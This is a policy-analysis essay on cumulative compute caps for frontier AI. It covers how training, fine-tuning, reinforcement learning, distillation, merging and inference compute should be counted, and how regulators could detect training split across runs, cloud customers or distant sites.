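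A score also depends on how hard the tester tries. If a model solves a task in 20 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. An old model tested with ten attempts can therefore appear better than a new one tested with a single attempt. A developer under a cumulative cap would benefit from testing the baseline more thoroughly than the updates, because a high baseline score and a low current score both make the total gain look smaller.

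Tests can be weak without any such motive. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. An Anthropic employee wrote in the LessWrong discussion that the tests had significantly understated the models' abilities, but that this mattered little because the models were far from the danger thresholds. That margin has since shrunk, and in February 2026 the company said that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

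Independent testers with a guaranteed budget would reduce these problems, but a capability cap, unlike a compute cap, would still be impossible to apply before training begins. Testers would have to examine the model repeatedly during training, when its abilities are hardest to judge, and stop the run when the model reached the limit.

### Limiting computing speed

A speed limit caps how fast a cluster of chips may compute. Aguirre's proposal includes one for running systems, and MIRI's draft treaty limits the size of unmonitored clusters. If a cluster can perform at most *s* FLOP per second, it needs at least *C*/*s* seconds to do *C* FLOP. Suppose the limit is 10^18 FLOP/s, about a quarter of what 10,000 H100s achieve at 40 percent of their peak speed. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take at least 116 days, and one of 10^26 more than three years.

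The rule needs no opening balance, look-back period or record of a model's ancestors, because inspectors only have to find out what a cluster can do today. Erben and colleagues list monitoring large clusters as one way to check reported totals, so regulators might have to collect much of this information under a cumulative cap anyway.

A speed limit also covers the use of a finished model, which a training total does not count. If a model performs 2×10^11 operations for each token, a cluster at the assumed limit can generate five million tokens per second, enough for 50,000 copies that each write 100 tokens per second. With ten times the hardware, the owner could run half a million copies or spend more computation on each one, and the model's training total would stay the same. Speed is probably the more relevant quantity for dangers that come from many copies working quickly together.

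But a speed limit does not cap total compute. A developer can keep training the same model for ten years and benefit from improvements in algorithms along the way. If the limit applied to each cluster separately, the developer could finish sooner by spreading the work over several. A speed limit would therefore work better combined with a cumulative cap, which would restrict the total.

### Regulating companies by what they spend

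Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan later proposed an alternative in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), in which rules for the most advanced AI would apply to large developers rather than to particular models. In their sample text, the rules cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and the test could use spending on compute instead.

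They compare AI companies with banks. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so the law can approve it as a product. A bank's mistakes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. An AI developer keeps changing its models and the software around them, and a security failure could affect all of them. Legislators could also track a few large companies more easily than the latest training methods.

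Rules that apply to a whole company, based on its research spending, could deal with risks that no FLOP total can measure. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. It might also create a new risk by combining a strong model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge with a weak model that has it.

Company limits also avoid some awkward questions about counting. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a large model that discovers a much more efficient design, which the company then uses to train a new model with little compute. A lineage rule that followed every causal connection would add the old model's training compute to the new model's total, but the amount added would be a poor guide to what the new model could do. Under the company rule, both models belong to the same developer, so nobody has to decide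 how much the old model contributed to the discovery.

A spending test misses developers who achieve a lot with little money, including those who start from someone else's published weights. A yearly test also lets companies avoid the rule by splitting their spending across years. A company that spends $900 million a year for five years has spent $4.5 billion without ever being covered, unless the law adds a second test for spending over several years. Developers could also avoid the rule by founding more companies, though Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the rule could treat closely related companies as one. Spending is also a loose measure of danger, since it rises whenever competition for researchers drives up their salaries.

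The proposal decides who has to follow the rules but not what the rules require, so it replaces a threshold rather than a cap. A legislature could turn it into a cap by limiting how much each company may spend on AI research. That would slow the search for better algorithms, which a compute cap encourages. It would also reduce safety research unless the law exempted it, and an exemption would give companies a reason to label as much of their work as possible as safety.

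Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a hybrid, in which a model's properties bring the company under rules that also apply to its other activities. If the trigger were 10^26 FLOP of training compute, a company could still delay the rules by splitting a training run. But once one of its models crossed that threshold, the rules would also cover its smaller projects, so it would gain much less by splitting them.

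## Does earlier compute carry over into later capability?

A cumulative cap counts a FLOP used two years ago the same as a FLOP used today. This is reasonable only if the earlier compute still makes the current model more capable, which depends on what the developer used that compute for.

Pistillo and Villalobos use a measure called adjusted compute, which is the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance by training a model from scratch. Suppose the computations behind a model sum to 10^26 FLOP. That sum overstates the model's capability if a developer could have matched it from scratch with 5×10^25 FLOP, and understates it if doing so would have taken 2×10^26 FLOP.

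### Training the same model for longer

In the opening example, a developer trains one model in three runs of 4×10^25 FLOP. If each run resumes exactly where the last one stopped, with the same kind of data, the result is a single run with two interruptions. The earlier compute carries over in full, so adding the three runs together gives the right total. The developer has to plan for this, because developers usually shrink the learning rate near the end of a run, and raising it again later can set the model back. The learning rate controls how far each step moves the parameters. A developer who intends to continue can save a copy of the weights before shrinking it and resume from that copy.

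Less carries over when a developer takes a finished model and gives it new material. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, carried out more than 450 training runs on models of up to a billion parameters. In the first stage, each model learned from web text. In the second, it either learned from code or mathematics, or the researchers enlarged it and continued with web text. This formula fitted the final error best:

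*L* = *A* × *D*₁^(−*α*₁) × *D*₂^(−*α*₂ + *α*₃ log *D*₁) + *E*

Here *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the numbers of tokens in the two stages, *E* is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are positive constants. More first-stage training lowers the error at the start of the second stage, but it also shrinks the exponent on *D*₂, so the second stage helps less. In an invented example, if the exponent falls from 0.10 to 0.07, ten times as much second-stage data removes 15 percent of the avoidable error instead of 21 percent.

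When Liew and Kato doubled the size of a model with half a billion parameters, the enlarged model led at first, but a model of the same enlarged size trained from scratch eventually overtook it. The new model had seen only as many tokens as the other saw after being enlarged, so by then the earlier training had become a disadvantage. *EvoLM* (2025) reports that once a base model had seen roughly 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, further general training added little and sometimes worsened the results of later specialized training.

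A simple sum of compute overstates the capability of these models, and discounting the old compute would be more accurate. But the discount would need to depend on how heavily the developer trained the base model for its size, which causes the effect, rather than on the age of the compute. Old compute carries over in full when a developer splits a run on purpose, so any discount would also reward splitting. The experiments are small, and nobody knows how large the effect is at the frontier. For successive runs on the same weights, the simple sum seems the better rule.

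### Fine-tuning can do a lot with little compute

Pistillo and Villalobos put the amount of fine-tuning needed to change a model's general capabilities at 14.4 percent of the original training compute, which they round up to 15 percent. They would ignore fine-tuning below that level, provided the regulator adds up the compute used in successive rounds.

The figure doesn't come from experiments with fine-tuning. They took it from the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers fitted to pre-training runs in 2022 and in which error falls with compute to the power of −0.15. Measured error varies by about 1 percent by chance, so they look for a fall of 2 percent to be 95 percent sure that the model has improved. The compute must then grow by a factor of:

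0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

If fine-tuning worked like extra pre-training, this would be the smallest improvement anyone could reliably detect. Even then, the figure may be too low, because the exponent in the Chinchilla formula applies only to the avoidable part of the error. A 2 percent fall in the whole error would therefore take more compute.

Fine-tuning on well-chosen data works much better than extra pre-training, at least on narrow tasks. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 45 to 68 percent after further training with about 2 percent of the original compute. Similar methods brought a model a tenth of that size to 63 percent. Under a 15 percent rule, the training behind the first gain would not count against the developer's cap. Erben and colleagues add that small models still seem to lack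 the larger ones' ability to reason across subjects.

Frontier developers have also fine-tuned models with far less compute than pre-training took. Erben's group estimates that Meta's supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B, in which the model imitates example answers, took about 1 percent of its pre-training compute. The research institute AllenAI used about 5×10^20 FLOP to teach its Tülu 405B model to favor the better of two answers, compared with 4×10^25 for the original training. The study reports that this method raised an average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

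A simple sum can therefore understate capability badly after targeted fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler's estimate that refinements can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute gives a sense of scale. If fine-tuning with 2 percent of the original compute is worth a fivefold increase, each FLOP of it does the work of 200 FLOP of pre-training:

(5 − 1) / 0.02 = 200

A regulator could multiply fine-tuning compute by 200 before adding it to the total, but then fine-tuning a model to be more polite would use up the allowance as fast as fine-tuning it to be more capable. Discounting the earlier compute would make the total even less accurate. Testing capability after fine-tuning looks like a better remedy than any multiplier.

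### Reinforcement learning takes a growing share

Reinforcement learning used to take up only a small share of compute. Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20 percent of the total for DeepSeek-R1. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months the gains came from post-training alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* similarly reports that OpenAI increased pre-training a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, but that developers have since mostly added large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing models.

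According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding company Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training the base model. Digital Applied is a marketing firm reporting this secondhand, and few companies publish figures that would confirm a general trend.

If many models share one base, the rules for a cap must specify whether the base's pre-training still counts. The best evidence that it should comes from Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained small models on records of human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of the two. A model's error after pre-training predicted how well it played after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 (1 would be a perfect match).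 Models that had seen more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The group found a similar pattern in a language model with a billion parameters trained on mathematics. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) likewise finds that, in a family of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models learn more from the same amount of reinforcement learning.

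Old pre-training thus makes new reinforcement learning more productive, so discounting it would be a mistake. But a simple sum ignores how the developer divides compute between the two, and the same total can produce quite different models depending on that division. In the chess experiments, the best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget. The group's fitted formula gives about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters and 28 percent for one with 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also gives pre-training the largest share, in a much simplified mathematical setting. Developers have good reason to divide compute well, so ignoring the division probably causes a modest error for models that one company plans from start to finish.

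The error is larger when a developer adds reinforcement learning to a model that has had little of it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve with a ceiling to the results. A hypothetical model might solve 30 percent of problems before reinforcement learning and be able to reach 70 percent at most. If it makes half of that gain with 10^24 FLOP and the curve's exponent is 1, it solves 50 percent at that point, 66 percent after 9×10^24 FLOP and just under 70 percent after 10^26. If pre-training took 10^26 FLOP, the first 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning adds only 1 percent to the sum but produces half of the possible gain. Going from 9×10^24 to 10^26 FLOP nearly doubles the sum but adds less than four points.

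Much of this compute goes into trying out answers rather than adjusting parameters. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing itself, used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to search for each move and 10^11 to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. They would count the search because the positions it produced were useful mainly for training that model. A rule that counted only the learning step would miss more than 99 percent of the compute.

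### What a student gains from a teacher

In distillation, the student is more capable than its own compute suggests. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, so each FLOP was equivalent to 2.5 FLOPs of ordinary training. They also report larger savings, mostly for programs that play games or control simulated agents. In one experiment, a student that watched expert teachers learned its tasks in about a tenth of the usual number of steps, and later surpassed an agent trained from scratch by 42 percent. With a technique called reincarnation, in which a new agent starts from an old agent's experience, developers needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match the old agent but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass it.

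These experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Some compare models by number of parameters instead of compute, and a student with a tenth of its teacher's parameters isn't necessarily as capable. In a newer comparison, reported in the DeepSeek-R1 paper, DeepSeek trained one model with 32 billion parameters on R1's answers and trained another of the same size directly with large-scale reinforcement learning. The distilled model solved 72.6 percent of the problems on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong high school students, while the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 47.0 percent.

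By contrast, the lineage sum overcounts, because it adds all of the teacher's compute to every student's total. The table is based on the assumption that the teacher was trained with 9×10^25 FLOP and that each FLOP used to train the student is as effective as ten would normally be.

| Student's own compute (FLOP) | Adjusted compute | Lineage sum | Lineage sum divided by adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|
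| 9×10^24 | 9×10^25 | 9.9×10^25 | 1.1 |
| 10^23 | 10^24 | 9.0×10^25 | 90 |
| 10^20 | 10^21 | 9.0×10^25 | 90,000 |

The lineage sum is nearly right for a student large enough to match its teacher and absurd for one like the hospital's letter-sorting program. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest making the threshold ten times lower for models that reuse others, which is the same as multiplying the student's own compute by ten. A cap could do this too, but never count more than the lineage sum:

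*count* = the smaller of 10 × *S* and *T* + *S*

*S* is the student's compute and *T* is the teacher's. The count is 9×10^25 FLOP for the first student in the table and 10^21 for the last. It also depends much less on records of the teacher's training, because *T* matters only when the student has used more than a ninth as much compute as its teacher. But the factor of ten is a rough guess based on old experiments, and a regulator would need to update it.

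### Merged and enlarged models

A merged model's total compute grows much faster than its capability, because models trained separately learn many of the same things. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each. Each model has to learn the same grammar, arithmetic and basic facts. Under the Chinchilla exponent, a single run of 10^26 FLOP would have about 29 percent less avoidable error than any of the ten (1 − 10^(−0.15) ≈ 0.29). Merging the ten may combine some of their separate skills, but it can't make ten repetitions of the same early training equivalent to one longer run.

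Erben and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the compute of merged models overstates the capability of the result, but for ordinary merging they would still add it up, counting any shared base model once. They treat models assembled from existing parts differently. If a developer joins ten trained models into a mixture of experts, a design that activates only some parts of the network for each token, they would count only the compute of the largest of the ten.

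Counting only the largest model's compute seems more accurate for a single merge, but under a cap it would invite abuse. A developer could train one model with 9×10^25 FLOP, merge it with nine others trained with 8×10^25 each, and report 9×10^25 instead of 8.1×10^26. The rule also fails if the developer merges the models every few hours and then trains them all further from the merged version. That is closer to one training run done in parallel, so the sum of the models' compute is roughly correct.

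Model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model, can make a sum of compute understate or overstate capability. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce, the small starting model accounted for 1 percent of the total compute, and the enlarged model needed about half the compute of one trained from scratch. If training from scratch would have taken 10^26 FLOP, the sum is around 5×10^25 and understates capability by half. Across the studies they collected, expansion reduced compute by 20 to 76 percent. But Liew and Kato's results show that this advantage can disappear when the base model was heavily trained and the second stage is long. Doubling the sum would be defensible for a lightly trained base but would increase the error for a heavily trained one.

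### What a fixed cap allows after three years

Even a sum that treats every technique correctly tells us less about capability as algorithms improve. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, uses a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. In December 2025, the research institute Epoch AI put the factor at about 6, and a researcher at MIRI has estimated 16 to 60. The nine-month doubling used in earlier examples is equivalent to a factor of only 2.5 per year.

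Suppose a legislature sets a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, then after three years a developer who uses the full allowance can reach a capability that would have taken 3³ = 27 times as much compute at the start. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, the multiple is 6³ = 216.

| Factor per year | What 10^26 FLOP is worth after three years, in FLOP at the start | Cap needed to hold capability constant |
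|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7×10^27 | 3.7×10^24 |
| 6 | 2.2×10^28 | 4.6×10^23 |
| 16 | 4.1×10^29 | 2.4×10^22 |
| 60 | 2.2×10^31 | 4.6×10^20 |

The choice of estimate matters more than most of the counting rules above. At a factor of 6, a government that halved its cap every year would still let capability grow threefold a year. At a factor of 60, the cap would have to fall to what a single H100 can do in about two weeks at 40 percent of peak speed, which no government could enforce. The estimates probably differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 figure is based on how well models predict text, so it leaves out most of what post-training adds. The highest rates also may not last three years.

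Algorithmic progress is the best argument for restating old compute in today's terms, as the gift tax does with old credits, but the restatement makes sense only if the cap falls at the same rate. Suppose efficiency triples each year and a developer used its full allowance of 10^26 FLOP three years ago. The regulator would now count that use as only 3.7×10^24 FLOP. If the cap has fallen to the same figure, the developer has no allowance left. If the cap is still 10^26, the developer can use nearly the whole allowance again, with methods 27 times as efficient.

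### Whether a cap would slow the search for better algorithms

Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a strict cap might also slow algorithmic progress. To examine this, Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two openly published model families, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. The transformer, the basic design of nearly all current language models, took about 4×10^19 FLOP and one machine with eight chips.

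About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under either of two severe limits: a cap on total operations (FLOP) at the amount used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, or a limit of eight H100 chips. Nine needed hardly any FLOP. One of these was ZeRO, a method of spreading a model over many chips. Its inventors could test it without training a full model but needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s, so a limit on hardware would have stopped them even though a cap on FLOP would not.

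Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. The count of innovations is only a rough guide to the effect of caps, because it gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. It also leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training and everything that companies keep secret. But researchers with less compute would presumably use it more carefully, so some innovations in the excluded half might have appeared anyway. The compute used for new innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need 10^24 FLOP, and a cap that seems generous today might restrict researchers by then.

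Barnett compares each innovation's compute with the cap separately, but a cumulative cap would add them up. One version he describes would allow an actor 10^21 FLOP a month. The experiments for FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the main steps in a transformer, took 6.2×10^20 FLOP. One such project would fit within the monthly allowance, but two would exceed it. The cap's effect therefore depends on whether experiments count toward it. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research and development compute at all three companies it compared, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai. A separate total for each model would exclude most of the compute used for experiments, even though the lessons from those experiments carry over into later models.

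### Compute used to answer a question

A trained model can do better with more compute per answer. It can reason for longer, or write a hundred solutions and have a program pick the best. Training totals don't include this compute because it doesn't change the weights.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of compute per answer can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. For mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to 1 million times the normal amount can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. In one mathematics test, writing ten times as many solutions helped as much as five times as much training.

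They suggest converting the extra inference compute into training compute and adding it to the model's total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally needs about 10^11 FLOP per token for inference. If its developer used a thousand times as much, the regulator would count the model as one trained with 10^26 FLOP. Their own example goes from 10^11 to 10^15 and calls this three orders of magnitude, although it is four. They concede that the conversion rate varies between tasks.

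A larger difficulty is that the customer, rather than the developer, often decides how much compute to use. Anyone can ask a model the same question a hundred times and keep the best answer. A limit on each request would therefore encourage customers to split a task across requests, just as a limit on each training run would encourage developers to split training across runs. To prevent this, a regulator would have to add up the compute used by all the requests for one task.

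The cost of extra inference offers some protection. A developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for extra inference at every use, which is expensive for a service with millions of users. But Epoch AI points out that the price of reaching a given capability this way falls quickly. The expense also matters little to someone who needs only one answer, such as the design of a weapon.

A running total is a poor fit for inference because inference usually doesn't change the model. Someone who used 10^20 FLOP on a hard question last month has the answer, but the model is no better at the next question. If a developer trains a model on the saved answers, however, the compute used to generate them belongs in the total as part of producing synthetic data. For other uses, a regulator could set the training cap low enough to leave a margin for the capability that inference adds. If extra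 inference can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute, a government that wants to prevent the capabilities of a 10^26 FLOP model has to set the cap at about 10^24 FLOP.

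## Can compute split across runs and sites be added back together?

An authority enforcing a cumulative cap can count only the work it knows about and recognizes as part of one project. A developer can split a project over time, by passing the weights from one run to the next, or across sites, by training at several at once. These two kinds of splitting leave different evidence.

Successive runs need to share only a file of weights, which the developer has to move just once between runs. To recognize the runs as one project, an overseer must know who ordered each job or which weights it started from. The overseer must also keep that record until the next run begins, which could be years later.

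Parallel sites normally exchange far more data. Each site holds a copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data, and the sites combine their updates after every step. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that no step can finish until every participant has done its part. An update is about as large as the model, so a model with 10^11 parameters stored in two bytes each produces about 200 gigabytes per site at every step. An overseer therefore needs to see the traffic between jobs that run at the same time.

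### Adding up jobs from cloud records

Seferis and Fist propose that cloud providers supply the figures. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that each one identifies its customers, and that providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body. The reports could identify customers by number instead of name. Providers already record which hardware a customer reserves, for how long, and how much data moves in and out. They would not need to read the customer's code or training data.

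It works in four steps:

1. The provider classifies each job. A job counts as training if the customer declares it as such. Otherwise, the provider compares the job's total FLOP, its speed in FLOP/s and the bandwidth between its machines with three preset levels. A job that reaches all three counts as training, and one that reaches only one or two counts as potential training. A job that reaches none drops out.
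2. For each customer, the overseer adds up the remaining jobs that follow one another in time.
3. The overseer also adds up jobs that run at the same time, if they exchange more than a set amount of data.
4. Finally, the overseer adds the successive and parallel jobs together.

If any of these sums reaches the legal limit, or the combined work exceeds a set speed, the customer's jobs go to inspectors.

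The last step catches projects that are split both across sites and into successive runs. Suppose two sites train a model together, using 2×10^25 FLOP each, and one of them then continues alone for another 7×10^25. The successive jobs add up to 9×10^25 FLOP and the parallel ones to 4×10^25, both below a limit of 10^26. All three jobs together use 1.1×10^26 FLOP, which is over the limit.

The levels in the first step have to be much lower than the legal limit, because small jobs may add up to a large one. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24. They also argue that disguising a job doesn't help the developer, because fake activity can make training look like something else but can't reduce the compute, speed or bandwidth it needs.

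The method adds up a customer's successive jobs whether or not they share weights. A company that trains three unrelated models one after another, with 4×10^25 FLOP each, would be inspected for exceeding the limit. If it trained them simultaneously with no traffic between them, the method would not add them up. The sum is therefore closer to a company total than a model total, and inspectors would have to find out which jobs built on which. If three unrelated companies pass one model from one to the next, the method counts them as three customers and misses the connection unless the rules on affiliates and joint runs cover it.

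The algorithm's input is a list of jobs that are running or booked, so a cumulative cap would also require the overseer to keep finished jobs on the list. Another problem is that companies that train in their own data centers, as Google does, would be reporting on themselves.

Seferis and Fist argue for their method but don't test it on data, so they don't measure how many split runs it would find or how many honest customers it would flag for inspection. They note that the workload records some providers have published don't represent frontier training. They prefer false alarms to missed runs, and assume that false alarms would be manageable because so few companies can pay for frontier training. Whether that assumption holds depends largely on the speed level.

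### How far back the count should go

Seferis and Fist would set the speed level so low that a developer who stayed below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. For 10^26 FLOP spread over three years, the average speed is:

10^26 / (3 × 3.15×10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.06×10^18 FLOP/s

An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4×10^14 FLOP/s, so this takes roughly 2,700 chips. Finishing the same work in 100 days would take about 29,000.

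Any customer that keeps 2,700 H100s busy on one job could therefore expect an inspection, even if it only uses the chips to answer users' questions, because a job counts as potential training based on its speed alone. That might be manageable, but if the legal limit were 10^24 FLOP, as in MIRI's draft treaty, the same calculation would give a threshold of only 27 chips, and inspectors would have to inspect a great many ordinary firms and universities.

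The two authors assume that a developer wants to finish within 18 months. They call a delay of three years or more "effectively safe", because the most advanced models will have improved by then. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to monitor the frontier, but much less so for a strict cap, because if the cap stops the frontier from advancing, a developer who takes three years to exceed it will not have fallen behind other developers.

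Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula from earlier work for the longest training run that makes sense:

*T* = 1 / (*g*_H + *g*_S + *g*_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, of algorithmic efficiency, and of spending on AI. A run longer than *T* would do worse than one that started later with better chips, better methods and more money. At present, the three quantities grow by factors of about 1.37, 3 and 3.5 a year. Their natural logarithms add up to 2.67, so *T* is about 0.37 years, or four and a half months. For a world under MIRI's treaty, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6, 50 and 3 percent, which gives a *T* of 740 days. A cap that slows growth therefore lengthens the time a developer can usefully spend on one run, so the authority has to keep its records for longer.

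If past use expires, a developer can get around the cap without even pausing between runs. Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP and a developer trains one model at a constant speed that uses that much in each look-back period. Old use then expires as fast as new use is added, so the counted total never exceeds the cap, however long training continues.

| Look-back period | Constant speed allowed (FLOP/s) | H100s at 40 percent of peak | Model's total after nine years (FLOP) |
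|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.2×10^18 | 8,000 | 9×10^26 |
| 18 months | 2.1×10^18 | 5,300 | 6×10^26 |
| 3 years | 1.1×10^18 | 2,700 | 3×10^26 |
| Unlimited | None after the cap is reached | – | 10^26 |

A look-back period makes the rule a limit on the average rate of compute use. That may suit a company's total, but not a model's, because the model keeps what it gained from earlier runs. The total for a single model or lineage should not expire, so the authority would have to keep records for as long as anyone might train the weights further.

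### How well training works across distant sites

Both studies regard parallel sites as the harder case, but they disagree about how well such training can work at large scale.

Ordinary training methods are too slow to use across distant sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over typical internet connections would take 5,000 years. Low-communication methods such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo avoid most of the data transfer between sites. Each site trains alone for a number of steps and then shares the net change in its weights, and the sites average these changes before continuing.

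Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut traffic about 500-fold, using models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on four servers with eight chips each. They argue that even a thousandfold cut would leave a large, regular flow of data at the frontier, and that nobody knew whether the methods would work there. They acknowledge one case in which their argument fails, where the parts of a model train almost independently and exchange very little data.

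Public projects have since become much larger. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet links. That took about 4.8×10^23 FLOP by the usual approximation (6 × 7.2×10^10 parameters × 1.1×10^12 tokens). The sites exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold, reducing traffic about 4,400-fold compared with sending full updates at every step.

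The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a conventional data center on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the model scored 80.6 and LLaMA-2 scored 84.3. The two models learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distance. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, and Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) says the new model would have been pleasing in 2023 or 2024 but is somewhat dated now.

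Google's own experiment comes closer to a controlled comparison. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that models trained with a newer version of DiLoCo averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventionally trained models. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth instead of 198. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions.

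Larger models have been trained across the internet, but only briefly. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a 100-billion-parameter model that the company Macrocosmos trained on 48 chips in five data centers. The run lasted about two days and covered 1.1 billion tokens, using around 7×10^20 FLOP, less than a seven-hundredth of the compute used for Covenant-72B. Cruz presents it as a test of the system. It shows that the system can run at that size, but provides little evidence about the quality of a finished model.

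Splitting training across more sites can also reduce the quality of the model. In *LACCO*'s (2026) tests, DiLoCo's error on a small model rose by about 7 percent when the number of copies trained in parallel went from 2 to 16, even with the same amount of data in each step. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) describes this loss of quality as the central difficulty and traces it partly to the way each site adjusts its updates before the sites average them. *MuLoCo* reports that a different adjustment method helps, with competitive results for a model with 15 billion parameters. If the loss persists at large scale, it helps the overseer by favoring a few large sites, which are easier to find than many small ones.

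Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, concludes from simulations that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed compute limit using hardware too small to fall under any proposed registration rule. It would be less efficient than training on a single large cluster. The simulator's main efficiency estimates rest on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, which Rahman extrapolates by a factor of up to 300 in model size and 250 in the number of copies. He considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

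The new results support different studies depending on the limit. Covenant-72B used about 0.5% of 10^26 FLOP, so Seferis and Fist can still say that nobody has publicly shown such training at the frontier. But it used nearly half of the 10^24 FLOP that MIRI's draft treaty would allow, and at that level Rahman's concern no longer depends on much extrapolation.

Seferis and Fist would base their traffic threshold on the size of a frontier model times the number of updates, lowered by a few orders of magnitude for safety. Covenant-72B shows that three orders of magnitude is too little. A lower threshold would flag more lawful traffic, though, and that traffic is growing. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to join data centers in different regions, because single sites are running out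 of power and space. Seferis and Fist treat outside traffic from a training job as suspicious in itself, but that assumption will hold less and less often. An honest operator could at least declare its linked sites as one job.

Covenant-72B also shows why grouping compute by customer isn't enough. About 20 participants took part at a time, and anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave. No single customer bought the compute, so an authority that counted by customer would find a collection of small accounts and no obvious person to count the total against. It could easily calculate the total by counting by model instead, because the project's organizers published the model's size and the amount of data.

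### Countermeasures for hardware outside the cloud

Rahman's study covers developers who own their hardware and don't report it, so no cloud provider has records to share. The ratings in the table are his judgments of how well each countermeasure would work against private groups and against states, and how much it would burden everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
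|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration by memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

The low rating for traffic monitoring doesn't necessarily contradict Seferis and Fist, because the two proposals involve different observers. Traffic could be useful evidence for a cloud provider, which can measure the traffic of one job and knows which customer ordered it. It could be nearly useless for an internet provider, which sees encrypted data from a vast number of connections and doesn't know which of them belong to AI hardware.

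Rahman's main proposed change is to require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, in addition to those over MIRI's speed limit of 16 H100s. Memory determines how large a model one site can hold, and some chips have a lot of it relative to their speed. He estimates that the memory test would force an evader to operate about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by roughly half. Ordinary research workstations and single servers would stay below the limit.

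A chip registry would record who owns each chip, and owners would have to report every transfer and retirement. It would work particularly well against distributed training, which needs more chips than a single cluster for the same result. Chips could also be located roughly by how quickly they respond to signals from known servers, since a reply can't travel faster than light. If many chips stopped responding, the authority would know something was wrong. But most chips already in use lack this function, and a developer could combine them with newer ones, so the registry would have a gap until the older chips wore out.

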